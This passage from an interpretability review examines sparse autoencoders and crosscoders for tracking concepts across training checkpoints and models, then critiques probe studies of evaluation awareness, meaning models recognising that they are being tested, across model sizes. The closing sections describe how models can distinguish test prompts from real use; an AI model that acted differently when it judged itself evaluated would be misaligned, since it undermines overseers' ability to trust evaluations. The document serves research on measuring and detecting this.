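With $k = 1$, a small change in the scores can look like a large change in the concepts. Suppose a general "exam question" feature scores 6 on every text at step 30,000, and each text's own subject feature scores 5. Only the general feature is active, so the share of active subject features is 0%. If the general feature's score falls to 4 by step 40,000, the share jumps to 100%, although no subject feature's score has changed. The reverse change would make the share drop suddenly.

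The top-k selection rule could explain why so many unrelated concepts switched off together between steps 20,000 and 30,000 and came back by step 40,000. It seems much less likely that the model forgot a large share of its subject knowledge and relearned it within 20,000 steps. The data don't settle this, but a simple check is to plot each feature's score before the top-k step, along with its rank among all the scores. If the scores rise smoothly through the jump, the selection rule created the jump.

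The evidence for the dip also comes from a single checkpoint, at step 30,000, and individual checkpoints can be unusual. He et al. found that their dictionary's fit dropped at step 116,000 in Pythia-1B, and they could not trace the drop to a particular kind of token. Running the 12B dictionary on all the released checkpoints from step 25,000 to 35,000 would show whether the dip is real and how gradual it is.

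### Alignment of the smaller models

Comparing models across sizes depends on rotating each smaller model into the 12B model's space. Sawmya and colleagues checked this rotation with two scores. CKA was above 0.90 even for the 14-million-parameter model. The correlation between the two models' tables of cosine similarities was only 0.34 at that size and rose sharply from 410 million parameters onwards, where the concepts also appear.

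Both scores stay the same under any rotation, so they can't be used to check whether this rotation maps the smaller model's physics direction to the right place. The sharp rise at 410 million parameters could mean that smaller models lack the subject concepts, or that they arrange them differently and a rotation can't line them up. Training a dictionary directly on Pythia-160M and looking for subject features would distinguish the two explanations.

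A flexible map can also err the other way, by finding agreement that has nothing to do with learned concepts. The control is to apply the same alignment to a randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. If many concepts became active, the 95% share for the trained model would be weaker evidence of learned concepts. The step-0 checkpoint of Pythia-12B is a random model and activated few concepts, but the group didn't align it, so it doesn't show whether alignment creates false agreement.

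In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on trained and randomised versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model label the features, then tested how well the labels predicted which tokens activate them. In many settings the labels scored about as well for randomised models as for trained ones, which makes a randomised model a demanding control. The gap narrowed as models grew, so label quality separates learned from unlearned features least well in the larger models, where researchers most want to use it. The randomised models' features tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens and, unlike the trained models' features, didn't become more abstract in later layers.

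### Dictionaries from different seeds

The choice of concepts to follow also depends on the autoencoder's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features from different starting weights on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order. They counted a feature as shared if its best match in the other dictionary had a cosine of at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder vectors. By this measure, 42% of the features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, 30% were shared.

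A researcher who trains a separate dictionary on each checkpoint therefore needs to measure, as a baseline, the turnover between two dictionaries trained on the same checkpoint with different seeds. With a single fixed dictionary, another seed might have given Sawmya and colleagues a different list of concepts with a different curve. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between seeds in smaller dictionaries and at lower $k$, which is encouraging for a dictionary with 512 features and $k = 1$, but nobody has retrained this dictionary with a new seed.

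Unmatched features can still be interpretable. One seed had a clear feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but its closest match in the other seed was nearly unrelated. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The features that don't recur have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns. Together, however, they cover small subspaces that do recur, and each dictionary divides those subspaces differently.

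Delisle and Tan found the opposite for the most important features. But most of those features recurred once they removed the dominant direction, so the two results may be compatible.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tests how well one seed's attribution graph can be reconstructed from another's. An attribution graph records how strongly features influence each other and the output. On a scale where 1 is exact and 0 is no better than an empty graph, pairing each feature with a single partner scored 0.22, while writing each feature as a combination of several scored 0.57. Comparing groups of features should therefore be more reliable than looking for one particular feature. Training one dictionary jointly on all the checkpoints also avoids having to match features between dictionaries.

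### Labels that promise too much

Even if a feature becomes active at step 40,000, its label may describe it badly. Sawmya and colleagues tested each label on five texts that activate the feature and five that don't. To score above 0.9, a label has to match all five active texts and at most one of the others. A label that fits only 80% of a feature's texts still passes about one time in three ($0.8^5 = 0.33$).

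The mapping from labels to subjects is even looser. The three "history" features are labeled "Social Dynamics and Influence", "Comparative Analysis" and "Ethical and Cultural Positions", and all three also count as economics features. The group reports that physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy were active from the first training steps, while history, biology, chemistry and business stayed at zero until about step 10,000. The early subjects have at least 12 features each and the late ones at most 7, so the early subjects had more chances for at least one feature to be active.

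A single feature could account for all five early subjects. The catalogue lists 66 distinct subject features, and 3% of 66 is just under two. If only one of them was active in the first 1,000 steps, it must be "Logical and Mathematical Concepts", because no other feature appears under both physics and law. It is listed under all five early subjects and none of the late ones. The reported order of subjects would then be little evidence of when the model learned physics or law.

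Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether features labeled as "reasoning features" represent reasoning. They used other researchers' method for finding such features, selecting the 100 that best separated written-out reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into the ordinary text. A feature that represents reasoning shouldn't activate much when words like "wait" or "therefore" are scattered through an unrelated passage.

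In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, the mean activation was 416.5 on ordinary text, 549.8 on the same kind of text with the inserted tokens, and 558.3 on real reasoning, so the tokens closed 94% of the gap between the means. The medians were 26.2, 68.5 and 144.2, a gap the tokens closed by only 36%, so a few very large values probably account for the larger effect on the mean. Ma and colleagues also used the most effective of eight ways of inserting tokens for each feature, which favours a large effect. Here, 45 of the 100 features responded noticeably to the tokens, and across their main tests that share ranged from 45% to 90%.

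Ma and colleagues had another language model write counterexamples for a sample of 248 features that didn't respond to the tokens. For every feature, that model found ordinary text that activated it and paraphrased reasoning that didn't. One "reasoning" feature responded to instructions for ironing shirts because it detected language about handling items separately. The model being studied may still represent reasoning, since Ma and colleagues note that the information could be spread over many features. They argue that the sparsity rule favours a simple recurring cue over a varied behaviour that comes with it.

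A smaller comparison supports this. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* tests GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B on the same ideas written in different forms, such as symbols and prose. The features most specific to a topic in one form mostly differed from those in another, with an average overlap of 0.15 in the smaller model and 0.18 in the larger one, where 1 means identical sets. About 1% of all features were active on a text in GPT-2, compared with 7% to 38% in Gemma, but the two models' dictionaries were trained separately, so that gap may have little to do with model size.

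Anthropic also relied on feature labels when it compared training snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the question matters beyond Pythia. A version of the token test would be easy to run on the exam questions. A researcher could insert the top words of a "physics" feature into law questions and test them at every checkpoint. If the feature responds to the words alone, it appears at the step when the model's activations for those words start to resemble the final ones.

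## Dictionaries trained jointly on several checkpoints

A crosscoder is an autoencoder trained on several models or checkpoints at once, so researchers don't have to match features between separate dictionaries. Each feature has one activation per input and a separate direction for each checkpoint, so the same feature can represent a concept even if the concept's direction changes during training.

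### One feature activation, several directions

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method in a research note that they describe as preliminary. The researcher runs the same text through every checkpoint $c$ and records the activation $a^c(x)$ at the same token and layer. The encoder adds up the evidence from all the checkpoints, and each checkpoint then has its own decoder:

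$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}\,a^c(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^c(x) = W^c_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b^c_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative scores to zero. If $d_i^c$ is the direction of feature $i$ in checkpoint $c$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_c \lVert a^c - \hat a^c \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i f_i\,\lVert d_i^c \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, with strength $\lambda$, that keeps the number of active features small. The penalty includes the decoder norm $\lVert d_i^c \rVert$ because otherwise training could lower the penalty by halving every feature activation and doubling the length of every direction.

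Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 on some text, and its direction is (0.5, 0) in an early checkpoint and (0, 1.5) in a late one. It contributes (1, 0) to the early reconstruction and (0, 3) to the late one, so it is three times as strong late in training and has turned by 90 degrees.

Researchers usually summarise a pair of norms as a relative decoder norm:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{B} \rVert}{\lVert d_i^{A} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{B} \rVert}$$

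A value near 0.5 means the feature is about equally strong in both models. A value near 1 means it is exclusive to B, and a value near 0 means it is exclusive to A. Intermediate values mean it is stronger in one model, so the feature above, with a value of 0.75, is stronger in B.

A checkpoint's decoder norm depends on both how strongly the checkpoint represents a feature and how many texts it represents the feature on, because all checkpoints share the same feature activation. Suppose a late checkpoint represents physics with strength 1 on every physics text, while an early one does so on half of them and doesn't represent physics on the rest. Without the sparsity penalty, the early checkpoint's norm $n$ would minimise the reconstruction error $\tfrac12(1-n)^2 + \tfrac12 n^2$, which gives $n = 0.5$. A checkpoint that represented physics at half strength on every text would get the same norm.

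### Feature strength over 32 checkpoints

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000. They used middle-layer activations from the 160-million- and 6.9-billion-parameter models on 800 million tokens. At each checkpoint, the crosscoder explained about as much variance as an autoencoder trained on that checkpoint alone, so it avoided the poor fit that a dictionary trained only on the final checkpoint can have on early ones.

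Most features fell into two groups. Some already existed in the random starting weights, dipped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly declined. Others started to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times. Most features also rotated sharply around step 1,000, ending up nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions, and rotated more slowly after that. A dictionary from the final checkpoint should therefore fit step 10,000 much better than step 500.

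Simple features tended to appear first. In the larger model, features that respond to the preceding token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence seen earlier in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The tendency is weak for features in general. A language model's complexity ratings for 100 features from the smaller model had a correlation of only 0.31 with the time of the peak.

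Ge and colleagues checked the decoder norm against linear probes. For each feature and checkpoint, they trained a probe to predict from that checkpoint's activations whether the feature was active. Across checkpoints, the probe's error and the feature's norm had an average correlation of −0.867. This is good evidence that the norm tracks how well a checkpoint separates texts where the feature is active from other texts. But the labels came from the shared feature activation, which depends on all 32 checkpoints, so the check can't show that an early model groups texts the same way.

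Crosscoders can also split one concept over time. Ge and colleagues found three features that respond to long repeated passages, each present for only one stretch of training, with an abrupt start and end. A researcher following only one would conclude that the model had learned to detect repetition and then forgotten it. After step 2,000, almost exactly one such feature was active at each checkpoint, but the total number of these features grew with dictionary size. Ge and colleagues describe this splitting as rare and mostly limited to features that are active very often. Before reporting that a feature has vanished, it is worth checking whether another with a similar direction appears at the same time.

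### The shape and height of a norm curve

He et al. trained crosscoders on weights instead of activations, using the rows of the output (unembedding) matrix, one per vocabulary token, at 32 checkpoints of each model. The crosscoders explained 81% to 92% of the variance in three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B. In Pythia, the matrix reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600, according to 20 of the 21 dictionaries they fitted. Ge et al. saw activation features change direction at step 1,000, which falls within this window.

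The shape of a feature's norm curve shows the feature's relative strength across checkpoints, but the curve's overall height is arbitrary. A feature contributes $f \cdot d^c$ to the reconstruction at checkpoint $c$, where $f$ is its activation and $d^c$ is its decoder vector. This product stays the same if we divide $f$ by 5 and multiply the decoder vector at every checkpoint by 5. The sparsity penalty depends on the same product, so training doesn't favour either version. Norms of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 at three checkpoints could equally well have been 1, 3 and 2. In both cases, the feature is three times as strong at the second checkpoint as at the first.

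A feature with a higher norm curve is not necessarily stronger, and a fixed cutoff on the raw norm is arbitrary. Ge and colleagues counted a feature as present wherever its norm exceeded 0.3, and found that most features lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints. If they applied the cutoff to raw norms, as their definition suggests, that figure depends partly on an arbitrary scale. Dividing each curve by its maximum, as He and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

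Even the shape of a feature's curve depends on how the researcher scales each checkpoint. Without scaling, general growth of the residual stream would raise every curve, so Ge and colleagues give each checkpoint's activations the same average norm. This created a different artefact in a GPT-2 model. The vectors that encode a token's position are very large early in training and, like massive activations, take up most of the norm, so features that exist from the start look weaker at early checkpoints than they are.

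The choice of checkpoints can also affect the results. In He and colleagues' main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of the features peaked early and then decayed. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02% did. Ge and colleagues reran their analysis with every second checkpoint and saw nearly identical trends, but that selection still covered the start of training.

### Importance for a task

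A feature's norm can grow without the feature becoming more useful to the model. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) therefore compared features by their effect on a task. The study used models of about 1 billion parameters from three families (Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM) and chose checkpoints where accuracy or activations changed a lot. It then trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on pairs and triplets of these checkpoints. The Pythia checkpoints came after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, or roughly steps 64, 512, 2,000 and the end of training.

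The task was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "is" rather than "are" after "The farmer". A feature's indirect effect (IE) at a checkpoint is the change in the log-probability of the wrong verb minus that of the right one when its activation is set to zero. Bayazit and colleagues estimated it from gradients and defined the relative indirect effect as

$$\text{RelIE}_i = \frac{|\text{IE}_i^{c_2}|}{|\text{IE}_i^{c_1}| + |\text{IE}_i^{c_2}|}$$

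If the effects are 0.2 at the first checkpoint and 0.6 at the second, the second checkpoint's share of their sum is 0.75. For three checkpoints, each one's share is its effect divided by the sum of all three.

In Pythia, the important features after 1 billion tokens responded to particular word pieces, such as the ending "-ans", or to single nouns like "woman". By 4 billion tokens they included a feature for plural nouns that refer to people, and by the end of training they included one for nouns formed from verbs. In BLOOM, which was trained on many languages, features shared across languages replaced features for single languages as training went on. The people who labelled the features did not see the RelIE scores.

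A feature for the singular noun "man" has shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 in the triplet of checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. The model may have stopped using the feature and then started again, or another feature may have taken its place at 4 billion tokens, as with the repetition features.

Bayazit and colleagues also removed each of the ten most important features in turn and compared the damage at two checkpoints. In Pythia, the ratio of the damage had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with RelIE and 0.787 with the relative decoder norm. The high correlation with RelIE is unsurprising because RelIE estimates the same effect. The correlation with the norm is more informative. The norm was a decent guide on average, but its correlation fell to 0.316 for one type of sentence between the checkpoints at 128 million and 1 billion tokens.

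RelIE can't correct a wrong decoder norm. Setting a feature's activation $f$ to zero changes checkpoint $c$ only by removing $f \cdot d^c$, where $d^c$ is the feature's decoder direction at that checkpoint. If the crosscoder gives that direction zero length, the indirect effect is zero even if the model represents the concept there and uses it. The crosscoder also captures less of the later model. Replacing the activations with their reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens and by 0.54 at the end of training, although Bayazit and colleagues note that early models already have a high loss.

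### Shared features that look exclusive

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that a crosscoder's decoder norms often make a feature look specific to one model when both models have it. The paper compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B using a crosscoder with an L1 penalty. The crosscoder found 3,176 "chat-only" features, defined as those whose base norm is at most a fifth of their chat norm, but most of them also existed in the base model.

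They call the first Complete Shrinkage, where the penalty removes a weak but real direction. We can derive it from the loss. Fix the feature activation at 1, let $\beta$ be the feature's true strength in one model, and let $n$ be the decoder norm that the crosscoder learns for that model. The part of the loss that depends on $n$ is

$$(\beta - n)^2 + \lambda n$$

Its derivative, $-2(\beta - n) + \lambda$, is zero at $n = \beta - \lambda/2$. A norm can't be negative, so

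$$n = \max\!\left(0,\ \beta - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

The penalty subtracts the same amount from every strength. At $\lambda = 0.4$, a feature with a strength of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model gets norms of 0.8 and 0. The feature is five times as strong in the chat model, but the crosscoder shows it as absent from the base model.

Across checkpoints, the same effect makes a feature seem to appear later than it does. If its strength grew by 0.1 every 1,000 steps from step 0, its norm would stay at zero until step 2,000. Ge and colleagues use a penalty based on tanh, which levels off for large contributions. Replacing $\lambda n$ with $\lambda\tanh(n)$ turns strengths of 1.0 and 0.2 into about 0.90 and 0, so strong features shrink less but weak ones can still disappear.

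The size of the effect depends on $\lambda$, which researchers often choose informally. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) set their L1 coefficient to 2 as a default based on experience, without tuning it systematically. Bayazit and colleagues used the same value. In the simplified calculation, a coefficient of 2 would remove any contribution shorter than 1. How much is lost depends on the scale of the activations.

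The other artefact is Latent Decoupling ("latent" is another word for feature), in which the crosscoder describes one shared concept with two exclusive features. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in both models and an activation of 3 on some text. A single shared feature adds $3 \times (1 + 1) = 6$ to the penalty. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with an activation of 3, together add $3 \times (1+0) + 3 \times (0+1) = 6$ and reconstruct both models equally well, so the loss does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

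### Latent scaling and BatchTopK

To detect such cases, Minder and colleagues fit each chat-only feature directly to the base model's activations $h^{\text{base}}$, a method they call latent scaling:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i) \rVert^2$$

They do the same for the chat model and take the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$, which is near 0 for a feature that only the chat model has and near 1 for one that is equally strong in both. In the shrinkage example, the chat direction has length 0.8, so the best scale is 0.25 for the base model (0.2/0.8) and 1.25 for the chat model (1.0/0.8). Their ratio is 0.2, which recovers the fivefold difference.

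They then repeat the fit on two parts of the activation separately to find the cause. If the penalty has shrunk the base direction to zero, the missing concept should appear in the base model's reconstruction error, which gives a high error ratio. If other base features cover the concept, it should appear in the reconstruction, which gives a high reconstruction ratio. Minder and colleagues accept a feature as chat-specific if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The cutoffs are judgement calls, but the L1 crosscoder did worse than the alternative below at every common cutoff they tried.

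The alternative, BatchTopK, drops the penalty. For a batch of $n$ inputs, it keeps the $nk$ largest values of $f_j(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert)$ and sets the rest to zero. Nothing pushes a small decoder norm towards zero, so the strengths of 1.0 and 0.2 can keep their true values. Splitting a shared concept into two features takes two of the $nk$ places instead of one, which discourages Latent Decoupling. Most of the chat-only features from this crosscoder passed both tests.

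They also tested whether the selected features account for the chat model's behaviour. They added the features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. Among the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms in the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half by norm closed 50% of this gap over the first nine response tokens, and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder the top half did no better than the bottom half, but ranking the same features by latent scaling worked almost as well as BatchTopK. So the L1 crosscoder contained many of the right features, but its norms were a poor guide to which ones they were.

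BatchTopK has its own bias, towards shared features. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it takes priority over an exclusive feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. Minder and colleagues tried selecting the top features separately for each model. This produced more chat-only features but also more decoupling, and it did not increase the number of features that passed the tests.

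### Models with different architectures

Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so a crosscoder can also compare models of different widths and designs. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) did this in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and for another pair that included GPT-OSS-20B. They first had to match token positions between the models because the tokenisers differ.

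In an ordinary crosscoder, few features are fully exclusive to one model. Even the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, so their Qwen norm was still about an eighth of their Llama norm. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, had also found that exclusive features are hard to interpret because they tend to be active on many inputs with no clear common theme. Jiralerspong and Bricken's solution, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, reserves some features for each model and shares the rest. It fixes the decoder norm of a reserved feature to exactly zero in the other model.

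With this design, a norm of zero is no longer evidence of exclusivity, because the researcher has imposed it. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the method on synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. It recovered more of these 102 than an ordinary crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was small, but it usually also labelled more shared concepts as exclusive. They argue that this tradeoff is worthwhile for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than checking a false alarm.

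There is no ground truth for real models, so the researchers built a separate test. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a feature's direction, and added the direction to each model's activations. A language model then rated how similar the resulting texts were. The reserved features transferred badly more often than the most exclusive features of an ordinary crosscoder, while shared features scored the same under both methods. This supports the design, but a feature could also transfer badly because the linear map is inaccurate for its direction.

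The features they found include one in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. The ordinary crosscoder found only one broader version of the Qwen feature, which was less exclusive by their measure.

### New concepts and new uses of old ones

Even a feature that passes latent scaling may not represent a new concept. Suppose the base model represents refusal only on requests for weapons, and the chat model represents it along the same direction on both those requests and insults. The best sparse description then has one shared feature for the weapons requests and one chat-only feature for the insults. Minder and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish a concept learned during chat training from an old one that has become active on new inputs. Comparing the chat-only direction with the base directions of other features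 would detect the simplest cases. This should also work between late Pythia checkpoints, where directions rotate slowly, but not across step 1,000.

The crosscoder also misses part of the difference between the models. Over full responses, Minder and colleagues closed slightly more of the gap to the chat model by transferring its reconstruction error than by transferring all the features. A behaviour could therefore change between two checkpoints without any feature's norm reflecting it. Minder and colleagues studied the middle layers of small models, and Ge and colleagues and Bayazit and colleagues also worked mainly with middle layers, so it is unclear how well the results carry over to other layers and much larger models.

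Researchers only partly understand how a crosscoder's settings affect its results. Ge and colleagues found the same two groups of features in Pythia models trained from different seeds, and again when they trained the crosscoder for the original model on a different text collection. He and colleagues found that the shares of early-decaying, persistent and late features varied with the width and sparsity of the crosscoder's dictionary, but the period of fastest change hardly moved. Claims about when most features change are therefore safer than claims about when a particular feature appeared. To check a single feature, a researcher could retrain the crosscoder with another seed and a different sparsity penalty, and see whether a feature that responds to the same texts appears at the same step.

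## Where a signal appears: comparing layers across models

Most of the crosscoder studies recorded activations at a middle layer chosen in advance. This works reasonably well for checkpoints of one model, which all have the same number of layers. Models of different sizes usually have different numbers of layers, and a signal may be strongest at a different place in each, so the choice of layer can decide the result.

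### Relative depth and the best layer

Relative depth is the layer number divided by the total number of layers, $\ell/L$. Layer 12 is at a relative depth of 0.5 in Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, and at 0.75 in Pythia-1B, which has 16.

Comparing models at a single fixed layer can mislead even when the models are equally deep. Suppose models A and B both have 40 layers, and a probe for some concept reaches its best AUROC, 0.80, at layer 10 in A and layer 30 in B. In both models, the score drops by 0.01 for every layer away from the peak. The models differ only in where the score peaks, but a researcher who probes layer 10 in both gets 0.80 for A and 0.60 for B, and would conclude that A represents the concept more strongly. Probing layer 30 gives the opposite result, and at layer 20 the models tie at 0.70.

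Researchers usually fit a probe at every layer, calculate each probe's AUROC on labelled test prompts, and report the highest score with its relative depth. The highest score is partly due to luck, as it is in a search over layer pairs. Choosing the layer on half of the prompts and reporting its AUROC on the other half removes that bias from the score, but it doesn't make the position of the peak reliable. If several layers score about the same, a slightly different set of prompts can move the peak from one end of the network to the other.

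Some researchers number layers from 0 and others from 1, and some read the residual stream before a layer's additions and others after them. A mismatch of one layer changes the relative depth by 0.06 in a 16-layer model and by 0.016 in a 64-layer model.

The layer where a signal peaks can vary erratically with model size. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) trained probes to detect hallucination in Pythia models, and they worked best at a relative depth of 45% in the model with 160 million parameters, 0% at 410 million, 47% at 1.4 billion and 25% at 6.9 billion. The paper describes the best layer as varying systematically with scale and architecture, but these four values show no trend. It notes that the 0% result, which corresponds to the embedding layer, may come from an error in extracting the activations.

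### The power-law claim and its re-examination

Evaluation awareness has had more of these layer comparisons than most concepts. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) showed that linear probes could separate test prompts from ordinary-use prompts in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Two later studies applied its method to models of many sizes:

1. Take 203 synthetic questions with contrasting answers, one that fits a test and one that fits ordinary use. One of them asks whether the model is aware that it is undergoing an evaluation, with the options (A) Yes and (B) No.
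2. At each layer, build a mean-difference probe from the activations for the two kinds of answer, pointing from ordinary use towards tests.
3. Run 400 new prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), 200 from tests and 200 from ordinary use. Project every token's activation onto the direction and average over the tokens.
4. Calculate the AUROC of these averages at every layer and keep the best layer.

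Chaudhary and colleagues applied this to 15 instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 3, Phi-3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS families for *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*. They scored each model by the distance of its best AUROC from 0.5, found that the score rose with size, and called the relationship a power law, that is,

$$|\text{AUROC} - 0.5| \approx a\,N^{b}$$

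for a model with $N$ parameters. The main text gives no value for the exponent $b$. A rising power law also can't hold indefinitely, since the distance from 0.5 can't exceed 0.5. If a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.3 and the exponent were 0.5, the curve would reach the limit at about 190 billion parameters. So even a good fit would be a weak basis for forecasting the largest models.

Manek repeated the measurement on 11 models from three other families:

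| Model | Best AUROC | Relative depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 |

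The score doesn't rise steadily with size in any of the three families. This is good evidence against a universal power law, but it doesn't contradict the rise that Chaudhary and colleagues saw, because the two studies' main analyses share no model family. Manek says the earlier study typically had one or two sizes per family, which is a little unfair, since it included five sizes of Gemma 3.

The studies also scored the probes differently. A layer with an AUROC of 0.2 separates the prompts as well as one with 0.8, but in the opposite order. Chaudhary and colleagues measure the distance from 0.5, so they would give both layers a score of 0.3. Manek takes the highest AUROC and would pass over the layer at 0.2. Some of Manek's models might therefore have a stronger signal than the table shows, at a different depth.

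Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen out of their main analysis because small Qwen models had unusually strong signals in late layers, the score didn't rise with model size, and other researchers had reported that Qwen models had seen benchmark data in training. Leaving out a family partly because its results look different makes the remaining trend look more universal than it is. Manek tested the contamination explanation by giving each model the first 60% of 50 SAD questions and comparing its continuation with the rest of the question. The overlap was similarly low in all three families (0.11 to 0.16 on a scale where 1 is identical). The test questions were also harder for every model to predict than comparable ones from the same data set, whereas memorisation should have made them easier. These checks would not detect a more general familiarity with writing about AI evaluations.

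Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, partly settle the disagreement because they used the same probe method on part of the same SAD task. Their results for instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 closely match Manek's, with an AUROC of 0.860 at layer 6 for the 1B model and 0.696 at layer 12 for the 3B model. For instruction-tuned Gemma 3, their AUROC rises from 0.680 at 1B to 0.755 at 4B and 0.810 at 12B, which supports Chaudhary and colleagues for that family. Their results for Gemma 2 differ from Manek's. They found that layer 4 was best for the 9B model, while Manek's figure corresponds to layer 41 of 42, and their score rises slightly from 2B to 9B, while Manek's falls.

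When Nayan and colleagues asked the models directly to classify transcripts, AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction tuning added 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. A trend across model sizes can therefore depend on how much tuning each model received.

### Do larger models recognise tests earlier?

The most striking result in Manek's table is that the signal appears in the last layers of small Qwen models but in the first layers of large ones. Manek cautiously suggests that small models need a lot of processing before superficial cues separate the two kinds of prompt, while large models represent the distinction early, as a property of the whole prompt.

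The layer numbers make this hard to believe for Qwen 2.5 14B. The model has 48 layers, so a relative depth of 0.021 is layer 1. Manek counts layers from 1 and reads the stream before each layer's attention step, so, taken literally, the best layer is the token embeddings. There, a word has the same vector wherever it appears, so a prompt's score is an average of fixed scores for its words. That average can separate prompts with different vocabulary, but it can't reflect the prompt as a whole.

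What the probe measures at that layer is stranger still. The method builds each direction from activations at the answer token, and at the embedding layer those activations are simply the embeddings of the letters, $e_A$ and $e_B$. Suppose the test answer is A in 110 of the 203 questions and B in the other 93, and the ordinary-use answer is the other letter. The difference between the means is

$$\frac{110\,e_A + 93\,e_B}{203} - \frac{93\,e_A + 110\,e_B}{203} = \frac{17}{203}\,(e_A - e_B)$$

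Scaling the vector to length one leaves only the direction from "B" to "A", and any other imbalance between the letters gives the same line. The probe would measure whether a prompt's words resemble the letter A more than the letter B, so an AUROC of 0.754 would not be evidence that the model recognises tests. If the layer numbers are off by one, the input has passed through one layer and the argument is weaker, but word cues would still be the simplest explanation. The 32B model's best layer is layer 2, whose input has passed through one layer.

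Probes can also respond to formatting, including at much later layers. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages of similar length. A language model then rewrote the chat messages in benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions. The probes classified 94.3% to 94.6% of the rewritten messages as evaluations at all five layers with published results, from layer 8 to layer 31. Rewriting the messages in a formal academic tone without the benchmark format had almost no effect.

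Devbunova then trained probes on data in which both kinds of prompt came in both formats. These probes misclassified only 4.8% to 7.2% of the rewritten messages, which suggests the model represents something beyond format. However, all the ordinary-use prompts came from one chat collection, and a probe might have learned to recognise that collection. The study didn't test layers before layer 8, so it doesn't directly test the early peaks in large Qwen models. It shows that a format cue can be equally readable over most of a network, and when it is, the position of the best layer means very little.

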